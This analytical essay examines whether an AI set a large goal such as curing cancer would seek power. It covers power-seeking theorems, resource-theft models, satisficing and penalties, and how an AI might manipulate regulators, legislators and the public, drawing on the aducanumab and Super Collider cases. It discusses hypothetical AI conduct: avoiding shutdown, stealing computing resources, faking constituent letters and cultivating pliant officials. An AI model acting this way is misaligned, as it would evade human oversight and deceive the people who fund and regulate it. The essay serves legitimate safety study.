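In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what an ideal agent would do under most goals, rather than under one fixed goal. They used a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. A discount rate, γ, sets how much future rewards count. At 0, the agent considers only the next step, and near 1, it values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward after discounting.

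They define the power of a state, s, as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward the agent would earn from s under an optimal policy. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

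Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that people have shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can move between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

In their main results, Turner and colleagues compare actions that lead to different sets of options. If one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set is optimal for at least as many reward functions. To count these functions, they swap the rewards between states in different ways. Shutdown usually leaves the agent with a single option, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

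Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when the discount factor γ is close to 1.

The results also have little bearing on an AI with one known goal. If its reward comes only from a cure, it will choose whichever action leads to the cure, even if another action would leave more options open. Whether it then has a reason to avoid shutdown depends on the details of the reward. If the cure counts equally whether or not the AI is running, the AI loses nothing when people switch it off. But if it expects people to abandon the cure without it, it has a reason to stay on.

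Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes an example in which the action that gives an agent more power is usually the wrong choice. That action leads to a state with a power of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the alternative, but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The alternative is optimal for the other two-thirds. These numbers fit a case in which one route leaves three destinations open, while the other reaches two of the same three sooner. An agent that wants one of those two would waste time by keeping the third available. Similarly, an AI close to a cure may have no reason to acquire a chain of laboratories.

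Turner has since said that he was wrong to defend reasoning about optimal policies, because trained AI systems do not follow them. But in his later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he still worries that people will turn AI systems into agents and instruct them to complete large-scale projects. He sees no good evidence that language models will threaten humanity's survival without being given a large task. Curing a disease is a large task, so his doubts about the general argument offer limited reassurance about an AI told to do it.

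### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

Thorstad's main objection is that showing power would help an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the law. To establish the danger that most concerns him, one would also have to show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

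Thorstad discusses a story by Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living person so that it can test millions of compounds. He thinks the story assumes that the system would have a very primitive understanding of its instructions. He put the case to GPT-4o, an older language model, which refused and gave moral reasons.

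This is good evidence that language models can recognise such a plan as wrong. It is weaker evidence about how an AI would behave months into a project, with access to a laboratory's accounts. Mass poisoning is also an easy case to judge, and an AI that would never give anyone a tumour might still see little harm in using another group's computers overnight.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that people choose an AI's goals. If designers made the agent in the bit universe care most about the region where people live, it would move resources into that region. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the theorem applies to every AI. But the worked model requires only an AI that cares more about a cure than about the rules for obtaining equipment, and designers could produce one by accident.

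His objection to Turner and colleagues is more technical. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, their theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many reward functions as either alternative. Either real agents would enter, which gives people an easy way to make them safe, or they would see that Dreamland is much like being shut down, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what they will do. The same problem arises with a scientific project, because a modeller can count a successful cure as one state or as thousands.

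The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has a narrower list of aims that many agents would share. As Thorstad reports, Gallow found that if we assume little about an agent's designers, the agent will tend only to keep its options open, preserve its present goals and leave less of the future to chance. Disempowering people might even reduce its options, since there would be fewer agents to interact with. But a scientific maximiser leaves less to chance when it spends resources on one more experiment, so Gallow's list does not rule out a growing demand for resources.

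In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited form of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. Each plan gives the agent a probability of reaching each outcome, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

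If extra resources widen the range of possible outcomes in every direction, they improve the agent's prospects whatever it wants. An agent that maximises its expected score, and isn't indifferent between all the outcomes, will then choose to have them, even at a small enough risk of something worse. The theft model is a simple case of this. The result covers an AI that cares only about one cure, unless the cure is already certain, in which case more resources can't improve its chances.

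Tarsney admits that real choices seldom meet this condition, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. He also shows that no ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of every kind of agent. An agent satisfied by nearly any outcome mainly wants to avoid a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants to be able to bring about a few rare successes. An AI that cares only about a cure is extremely hard to please, since a world without the cure is worth nothing to it.

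Gallow warns that the claim becomes trivial if power simply means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney also considers what an agent would lose by seeking power. In his account, near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already good or the losses would be large. In a world like today's, with many strong rivals, seeking power is usually very risky. An AI with a generous grant in a closely watched laboratory has good prospects and would lose a lot by stealing, so by his argument it has little reason to steal.

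### Why stopping at "good enough" may not work

A satisficer seems well suited to science, because one cure is enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea of satisficing to a 1956 suggestion by Herbert Simon. In the resource model, a satisficer with a grant of 3 already has the 95% chance of success it aims for, so it needs no more resources.

An AI cannot simply observe that a disease is cured. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its new drug is useless, and each trial catches four out of five useless drugs and never rejects a good one. That chance falls to about 2% after the drug passes one trial, 0.4% after two and 0.09% after three, but it never reaches zero. An AI that must be 95% sure can stop after one trial, or after three if it must be 99.9% sure. An AI that maximises its certainty keeps testing, like Bostrom's agent that goes on checking its 32 paperclips, and every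 new trial needs more patients.

Repeating short trials also can't resolve some doubts, such as whether a drug causes harm after twenty years. If these doubts amount to 2%, a satisficer that must be 99% sure can never reach its threshold this way. Depending on its design, it could then stop and tell people that it has failed, or it could fall back on the best plan it can find, which would make it a maximiser.

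If the grant is small, a threshold that people set to restrain the AI can also give it a reason to steal. With a grant of 1 unit, honest work gives a 63% chance of success, far below a threshold of 95%. If the chance of detection were 2%, the AI could reach the threshold by stealing about 2.5 units.

Even a satisficer that can reach its threshold honestly may choose an extreme plan. With a grant of 3, honest work gives a chance of success just above 95%, while stealing 2 more units with a 2% risk of detection gives about 97%. Both plans meet the threshold, so the threshold alone gives the AI no reason to prefer the honest one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares observe that building another powerful agent to pursue the goal is a "surefire way to satisfice". A satisficer could therefore meet its threshold by handing the cancer project to a maximiser.

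Designers could add a rule for choosing between plans that pass, such as taking the one that uses the fewest resources. The rule would have to count stolen and borrowed resources, as well as those used by any contractor or other AI working on the project. If it counted only spending from the project's own account, it would favor stealing resources over buying them.

### Spending limits, deadlines and penalties

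Under a spending limit, the AI may not use more than a set amount, however much good the extra resources would do. With a limit of 3 normal budgets, a maximiser in the resource model has a 95% chance of success and no permitted way to raise it. A charge per unit is less reliable because its effect depends on how hard the problem is. The charge of 0.01 stops the AI at 4.6 normal budgets in the original model, but at about 23 if the problem is ten times harder.

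The charge does little to prevent theft when money is short, even if it applies to stolen resources. With a grant of 3, theft is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below about 4% without the charge, or about 2% with it. With a grant of 1, the charge lowers that threshold only from about 33% to about 31%.

A fixed limit may end a worthwhile project. ITER's estimated cost has more than quadrupled since 2001, so a limit based on the original estimate would have stopped construction long ago. The AI therefore needs a way to ask for a higher limit and has to accept a refusal. If it cares only about the cure, it has no reason of its own to respect the limit, and people must again rely on detection.

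Deadlines leave less time for slow ways of gaining power, such as building factories or cultivating allies. Turner and colleagues' framework gives this some support. If rewards are random and the agent considers only the next step, it is as likely to enter a room with few options as one with many. Their conjecture about accumulating resources applies only when the agent values the distant future almost as much as the present.

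But time pressure also makes drastic shortcuts more attractive. In Russell's story, the system gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to find a cure. A cutoff is probably safer than a reward for finishing early, since the AI gains nothing by finishing well before it. But an AI that expects to miss the cutoff is in much the same position as one with too little money.

Another approach is to penalise side effects. AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, interviewed Turner about attainable utility preservation, a method he developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. The method penalises an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Taking over a computing cluster would greatly increase what an AI could do, so the AI would be penalised even if nobody noticed.

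In the resource model, with a penalty of 0.05 for each unit above the grant, an AI granted 3 units would gain nothing by stealing 2 units, even with no risk of detection. An AI granted 1 unit would still gain from theft if the chance of detection were below about 23%. A larger penalty would prevent this too, but might also prevent useful work. A cure for cancer would itself change hospitals, drug companies and millions of lives, and designers would have to specify which of these changes the AI should avoid.

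Thorstad suggests several other remedies, including risk aversion and bounded utility, which caps how much an outcome can be worth. Neither helps much with an all-or-nothing goal. The resource model already caps the value of success, and the maximiser still never stops. When the only possible outcomes are a cure and no cure, even a very risk-averse agent prefers whichever plan makes the cure more likely. Risk aversion would matter only if the agent regarded being caught as worse than ordinary failure.

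He also proposes that an AI estimate how likely people are to judge an action morally acceptable rather than catastrophic, and ignore actions that score too low. This would rule out giving everyone tumours, but probably not secretly using another group's computers, which is wrong but not catastrophic.

His suggestion of moral side-constraints is better suited to preventing ordinary theft. An AI that won't take resources without permission stays honest however large its grant is and however likely it is to be caught, because it doesn't weigh theft against the benefits. Designers would have to train it to keep to this rule even when the project was failing. Thorstad thinks critics have yet to show why this should be especially difficult, given how well language models already understand moral rules. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether reliably removing unwanted tendencies from AI agents will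 be hard.

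## Do regulators, funders and the public become targets of influence?

An AI has a reason to influence regulators, funders or the public whenever its goal depends on what they decide. Teaching it never to take anything without permission doesn't remove this reason, because the AI then depends even more on getting permission. The danger depends on how it tries to get permission, and on whether people asked it to produce knowledge or to obtain a favourable decision.

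### Who can stop a project

| Who | What they can stop | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics boards | A trial in people | Risks that the likely benefits justify, and informed consent |
| Patients | Their own part in a trial | Hope of benefit, and trust in the people running it |
| Drug regulators | Trials and sales | Evidence of safety and benefit, and reliable manufacturing |
| Nuclear regulators | Building and running a plant | Limits on radiation doses, trained staff, records of radioactive material |
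| Funders and investors | Further spending | A return, or results worth the cost |
| Insurers and public health programmes | Payment for an approved treatment | Benefit to their own members at an acceptable price |
| Local communities | The site and its permits | Safety, jobs, little disruption |
| Legislatures | Public money, and the rules themselves | Value to the public, and often jobs in members' districts |

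Some of these requests have little to do with whether the science is right. Better data may satisfy a drug regulator, but a legislator may care more about where the factory will be.

An AI could deal honestly with regulators, funders and the public by supplying evidence they can check, such as a drug's complete trial results, even if those might count against the drug. It could also argue openly for one decision, as long as its audience knows who is speaking and what they want. Manipulation means getting a decision by deceiving people, hiding who is behind a message or exploiting their fears, so that they have no fair chance to judge. The line is not always clear, because a company that publishes only its favourable trials may mislead a regulator without writing anything false.

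### "A drug that works" and "an approved drug"

The wording of the goal affects which of these methods an AI has reason to use. Suppose, for illustration, that its candidate drug has a 50% chance of working, and that the regulator approves 90% of drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. Suppose also that the AI could persuade the regulator to relax its standards and approve 50% of the drugs that don't work.

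| Goal | Chance of success with the careful regulator | Chance with the relaxed regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that works | 50% | 50% |
| An approved drug | 50% | 70% |
| An approved drug that works | 45% | 45% |

Only the AI that wants an approved drug gains by making the regulator less careful. The AI that wants a drug that works would lose information about whether the drug works. An approved drug has a 90% chance of working if the regulator is careful, but only a 64% chance if the regulator is relaxed. A rejection by the careful regulator is also a good reason to try another molecule.

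An AI asked for "a drug that works" still has some incentive to influence people, because it needs an ethics board to allow the trial and patients to join it. If the goal is an approved drug that works, the AI has a reason to influence the regulator too. The regulator in the example wrongly rejects a tenth of good drugs, and preventing those rejections would raise the AI's chance of success from 45% to 50%. An AI that is sure its drug works may therefore see a doubtful reviewer as an obstacle, and it would behave the same way if it were sure but wrong.

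Approval is also much easier to observe than benefit. A company knows whether the regulator has approved its drug, but it may take years to learn how much the drug helps patients. People who want a clear measure of success are likely to choose approval, perhaps without noticing that they have changed the goal.

An AI that wanted a drug approved could probably gain more by negotiating an easier test than by focusing on the final review, because drugs fail much more often in phase 3 than at that stage. An easier test might measure a change in the blood or brain instead of a change in how patients feel.

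### The approval of aducanumab

The FDA's 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, shows that a drug's approval can be a poor guide to its benefit. Its maker, Biogen, stopped both phase 3 trials in March 2019 after an independent analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. At a conference that May, Biogen's head of research discussed the data with the director of the FDA's neuroscience office, who suggested a formal meeting. The company and the agency then formed a joint working group to re-examine the results.

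*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the staffs of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen, the drug's maker, in the year from July 2019. After the FDA's statisticians raised doubts about the evidence for the drug, the joint FDA-Biogen working group stopped inviting them.

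The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the outside experts who would advise on the drug. The FDA drafted one paragraph, and its staff then asked Biogen to move it into the company's section. The statisticians first saw the document two or three days before their comments were due.

None of the FDA's 11 advisers recommended approving Biogen's drug aducanumab when they met in November 2020. The following April, a council of senior FDA experts also viewed ordinary approval unfavourably. Within three weeks, the agency told Biogen that it would consider "accelerated approval", which allows a drug for a serious disease to be sold if it has an effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The FDA approved aducanumab in June because it reduced amyloid protein plaques in the brain, and gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete a trial testing whether patients benefited.

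The FDA cooperated in much of what the House committees' staff criticised, and suggested some of it. It recommended a label covering all people with Alzheimer's disease, though the trials had included only those in the early stages. An AI that wanted a drug approved might therefore not need to deceive anyone. It could look for officials who already hoped the drug worked and keep working with them, while sceptical colleagues dropped out of the discussions.

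The FDA disputes the criticism, saying in a statement quoted by Good Morning America that it based the decision on a scientific evaluation of the data. An internal FDA review found the early contacts with Biogen unusual but appropriate, although it concluded that the joint briefing document was a mistake. Democrats alone conducted the congressional investigation, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022). But the main facts come from the agency's and the company's own records.

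### Asking a legislature for money

Physicists who wanted to build the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a particle accelerator in a ring-shaped tunnel 87 kilometres round under Texas, needed votes from Congress every year, though they had no regulator to convince. In 1989, the House of Representatives backed construction by 331 votes to 92. In October 1993, after the project had spent about $2 billion, the House voted by 282 to 143 to end it (American Institute of Physics, *House Vote on Termination of the SSC*, 1993).

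Few of the opponents thought the science was bad. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) quotes Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the effort to kill the project, calling it "good science" but not affordable science. The estimated cost had risen from $5.9 billion in 1989 to nearly $11 billion. The government had expected about $1.7 billion from other countries, but by 1992 only India had pledged a contribution, worth $50 million.

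Supporters of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) used both open advocacy and misleading claims. Kevles writes in *Good-bye to the SSC* that they told Congress the project had awarded about 20,000 contracts to businesses in most states. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana had opposed the project but became a powerful ally after a company committed to making the magnets at a large factory in his state. A deputy energy secretary also indicated to a congressional committee that work on the SSC's magnets had made magnetic resonance imaging possible. But Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate in physics, testified that neither the imaging nor the magnet industry had come primarily from accelerators.

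None of this saved the collider, but Congress kept funding the space station, which had many of the same problems. AIP attributes the difference partly to the station supporting more jobs in more places. An AI told to get a large machine funded could learn from this to spread contracts across as many districts as possible, even if that made the machine more expensive. Each contract would be legal and public, but thousands of people would have a reason to defend the project whether or not it was worth building.

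Allies also make demands. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, argues that a few thousand particle physicists had too little political influence to win more than $5 billion for the collider by themselves, so they gave up much of their control to stronger partners. Texans' hopes for high-tech jobs then helped opponents portray the collider as wasteful local spending. Europe's rival machine survived its own cost overruns, in part because a council of member states protected its managers from yearly funding battles. An AI could conclude that it should seek similar protection, which would make its project harder to stop even when there were good reasons to stop it.

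Mary Lasker, a wealthy campaigner for medical research, had more success with Congress. In December 1969, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which she had founded, took out full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". The committee suggested conquering the disease by the country's 200th birthday, in 1976, and warned that 34 million Americans then alive would die of it unless researchers found new cures.

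When a cancer bill seemed likely to stall in a Senate committee in 1971, Lasker telephoned Ann Landers, a popular advice columnist, who wrote a column urging readers to contact their senators. Lasker recalled in an interview for Columbia University's oral history office that one senator received 60,000 letters and another, who wasn't on the committee, received 28,000. Her own organisation had been contacting cancer societies around the country, but she thought a few hundred letters to each senator would have been a remarkable result from that work.

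Lasker then turned to the House. Her committee ran advertisements in selected members' districts that quoted the column and asked people to telephone or send telegrams. She also told Columbia University that she had personally paid for most of an American Cancer Society advertisement stating its position on the Senate's bill. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971, with Lasker in the audience (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022).

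Most of this was open advocacy by someone who believed in her cause. But the advertisement promised more than anyone knew how to deliver, and a cure "proved elusive", as the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* puts it. Readers who didn't know that Lasker was paying for the Cancer Society's advertisement may also have counted her and the society as independent advocates. Senators took the letters seriously because they believed each came from a voter who had bothered to write. An AI could exploit that belief by producing 60,000 letters under invented names in an afternoon.

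### Changing what the regulator asks for

A project that cannot easily satisfy a rule can try to change it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) claimed authority over commercial fusion in 2009 but put off writing rules until the technology was closer to use. It later considered whether to regulate fusion machines much like fission reactors, to regulate them as users of radioactive material, as it does many hospitals and factories, or to combine the two approaches. In April 2023, the NRC unanimously chose the materials approach, which fusion developers had lobbied for, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes First Dedicated Regulatory Framework for Commercial Fusion Machines*.

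Congress supported this choice in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which classed the radioactive material that fusion machines produce as "byproduct material". The NRC published its proposed rule on 26 February 2026 and took public comments until 27 May. According to *Fusion Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Foley Hoag, the rule would limit radiation doses and let developers decide how to meet the limits. Applicants would have to describe the machine and their emergency procedures, training and methods for tracking radioactive material.

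Companies don't have to wait for the final rule. Foley & Lardner's *From Patchwork To Framework* (2026) explains that many states already license radioactive materials under agreements with the NRC, and that these states would keep control of the fusion machines they license. By September, Tennessee had issued a commercial fusion licence to Type One Energy, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026).

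The fusion developers had a good technical argument for a lighter rule, because a fusion reaction stops when conditions in the machine go wrong and so cannot melt down as a fission reactor can. A company can therefore lobby for a lighter rule and still want a safe plant, and it knows things about its machines that regulators need to hear. But every company that hopes to build a fusion plant gains from a lighter rule, whether or not its design is safe. An AI that aimed to build one would have the same reason to lobby, and its technical knowledge would make it useful to the officials writing the rule.

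### Is recruiting allies part of science?

The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought work of this kind was a large part of science. His essay "Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World" (1983) follows Louis Pasteur's research on anthrax, a disease that was killing French livestock. Farmers cared about their animals but had little interest in microbes. Pasteur studied the disease on farms, grew the microbe in his Paris laboratory and produced a weakened form that worked as a vaccine. He could then tell farmers that they needed his laboratory to save their animals. At a public trial in 1881, he showed that the vaccine worked outside the laboratory, but only on a farm that adopted some of the laboratory's practices, such as disinfection and careful record-keeping.

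In *Science in Action* (1987), Latour describes a laboratory head who constantly travels to meet officials, companies and journalists, while a colleague stays at the bench and regards only the bench work as science. Latour argues that the colleague can stay there because the head finds money and support. On this view, an AI cannot do ambitious science unless it recruits allies or someone else recruits them on its behalf.

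Olga Amsterdamska, a sociologist of science, attacked the book in a 1990 review, "Surely You Are Joking, Monsieur Latour!" She objected that Latour turns science into a contest won by the side with the strongest alliances, which leaves no room for the difference between convincing people with good reasons and defeating them by other means. That difference matters here because, even if Latour is right that a cure needs allies, the need for them doesn't determine whether an AI would win them with trial results or with false promises.

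Latour could answer that Pasteur also needed the microbes to behave as he had predicted, and that persuasion could not have kept the vaccinated sheep alive. The need to be right restrains anyone whose claims other people can test quickly, but much less so when the test takes years, as it does with Alzheimer's disease.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of people who had chatted with an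 AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points and beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had defeated them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

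In the fourth experiment, participants talked to one of the fundraisers or to Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost at once. When the researchers held them to human speed and length, they did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell the two apart.

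The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

These experiments provide little direct evidence about expert regulators. The participants were paid volunteers who had a few minutes, no colleagues to consult and no duty to check what they read. An FDA reviewer has months, access to the data and a professional reason to look for mistakes. The AI systems' advantage was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, although these were still members of the public. Changing someone's view of a policy is also different from getting an official to sign an approval that colleagues and courts may examine.

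Other people who can stop a project are in a situation more like the participants'. A patient deciding whether to join a trial may have one conversation with someone who knows far more, and a resident may read a few messages before a local vote. An effect that fades within months could be enough, because by then the patient has enrolled or the council has issued the permit.

### Can approval systems resist an AI?

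Regulators already deal with applicants who badly want a favourable decision and can spend billions seeking it. The applicant has to prove its case, statisticians can reanalyse its data, inspectors visit its factories and outside experts advise in public. An AI would be another such applicant, and these checks would work without anyone having to trust it.

Aducanumab partly supports this reply, because safeguards outside the FDA kept most patients from receiving the drug after those inside the agency failed to stop it. The FDA's statisticians and outside advisers saw that the evidence was weak, and three advisers resigned in protest when the agency approved the drug anyway. Several large hospitals refused to give it. In April 2022, Medicare, the US health programme for older people, decided to pay for it only for patients in approved studies. Biogen had hoped the drug would earn up to $18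 billion a year, but it earned $3 million in 2021, and the company dismantled most of the drug's sales operation in 2022.

An AI whose goal was approval would have succeeded in June 2021, but one whose goal was for as many patients as possible to take the drug would next have had to persuade Medicare to cover it.

The safeguards also depend on what applicants provide. The FDA does not normally run its own trials, so the company that wants approval also designs the trial and collects the data. An AI running a trial could influence the result before a reviewer saw it by choosing the patients, doses and measurements. Regulators can limit this by agreeing on the trial's plan in advance and having independent people hold the data.

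They could also limit how much an applicant may send and how often it may call. The experiments on persuasion suggest this would help, since AI systems lost their advantage when they had to write briefly and slowly. Keeping a record of every contact would help too; the FDA could not say how many times its staff had spoken to Biogen.

All of these measures require experienced staff. The NRC has been losing them, and a White House budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. An NRC commissioner told Congress in May that those who had left were among the most senior and experienced. A smaller agency facing longer applications may come to rely on the applicant's summary, or on an AI to check it.

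Legislatures and the public have fewer formal protections. Nobody has to prove the claims in a newspaper advertisement, and Senate offices don't check the claims in the letters they receive. Their main protection is that people competing for the same money have a reason to challenge false claims. The physicists who told Congress that the claims about medical imaging were false worked in fields where people feared losing funds to the collider. A project to cure cancer may attract fewer such opponents, because hardly anyone wants to campaign against it.

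## How much experiment, data and computing does design alone need?

An AI can finish a mathematical proof with computing power and existing papers. Designing a new drug or a fusion power plant also takes new experiments, some of them on machines that cost billions of dollars. If the task ends at the design, the AI doesn't have to find trial patients or factories, but it may still need laboratories and test machines to produce a useful design.

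### Can thought replace experiment?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, used a story to argue that a much more capable mind would need far less data than people do. He imagines a world in which the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. Stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After a month and a half the pattern stops, leaving about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte, which form a grid of numbers. People study it for ten years before a second grid arrives, and for another ten before the third. By the fifth, they understand the physics of the world in the message well enough to predict the new grid almost exactly.

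Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence he had. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

He accepts that there is a theoretical limit to what a given amount of data can reveal. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick one possibility out of about a million. Chemists often estimate the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10^60, so 200 bits, less than a short text message holds, could in principle single one out.

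The quantity of data therefore rarely holds up a new drug. Its relevance matters more because, as Yudkowsky also mentions, a bit carries no information about something it has no correlation with. A video of a falling apple is good evidence about gravity but almost useless for predicting whether a molecule will damage patients' livers. He could reply that even a faint correlation is useful to a mind with enough computing power. But the ideal reasoner he describes simulates every possible universe with simple physics and looks for the ones that match its observations, which would take infinite computing power. A real system might need many more processors to make do with fewer experiments.

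The people in the story also rely on more than thought. The second grid refutes one of their two main theories, and the third forces a major change to the other. They eventually reach the aliens' internet, read their physics papers, order materials from their laboratories and trick somebody into mixing them. They need fewer experiments of their own in large part because they use the aliens' results and equipment.

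In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects more obstacles to limit what intelligence can achieve. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he thinks other things would similarly limit a very intelligent system: slow experiments, missing data, complexity that makes some systems unpredictable, rules and habits that people are unwilling to change, and the laws of physics. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. He concludes that curing cancer may take some minimum time, however much intelligence is available.

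Only some of these obstacles give an AI a reason to seek resources. Slow experiments are a reason to run many at once, which takes more laboratories, and missing data is a reason to build instruments. The laws of physics give no such reason, because no budget can change them. Amodei's example of missing data is particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. That would take billions of dollars and the support of a majority in Congress, which the Superconducting Super Collider lost before it was finished.

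Amodei also thinks that an AI could find ways around human rules, within ethical limits, for example by helping to create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. This would replace some of the waiting with political work, for which the AI would again need influence.

Some of his evidence suggests instead that ideas are in short supply. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope or a way to edit genes, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He adds that many successful projects began with little money. An AI that noticed such possibilities in published results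 could save decades without asking for a laboratory.

But as well as reading, the AI he has in mind orders materials, controls robots and tells people which experiments to run. He says treating AI as merely a tool for analysing data is the most common misunderstanding of his view.

### Proofs on a fixed budget

Mathematics is the best test of what thought alone can do, because a proof needs no measurements. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 that were still open (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). To solve one, an AI must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

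Each of five AI models had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. The models had no internet access, so any extra computing had to come from Epoch AI. They did have copies of 476,000 mathematics papers and software for algebra and for writing proofs.

Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, and the number of problems it had solved at least once rose to five.

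| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The successful ones cost at most $5,400, so about 97% of the money went on attempts that failed. Failures make up an even larger share of the cost of proofs than of the cost of drugs.

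Three of the five problems needed more than $300 on every successful attempt, so the original limit would have stopped Astra before it reached a proof. Bigger budgets made no difference on the other 63. An AI that runs out of money partway through a search cannot tell whether more would help, so if it cares only about the proof, it has a reason to want another $300. Minsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis depends on the same uncertainty, though the sums here are small.

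A better model can achieve more than a bigger budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and that many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI made that release on 6 October 2026, publishing 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. That is about one group for every eleven problems. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each group used the equivalent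 of about 32 hours of that thinking. Neither figure includes the computing used to train the model.

Estimates that leave out failures can make discovery look extremely cheap. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the computing for solving ten earlier problems would cost about $2,000. That is $200 a problem, less than a hundredth of what Epoch spent for each problem Astra solved.

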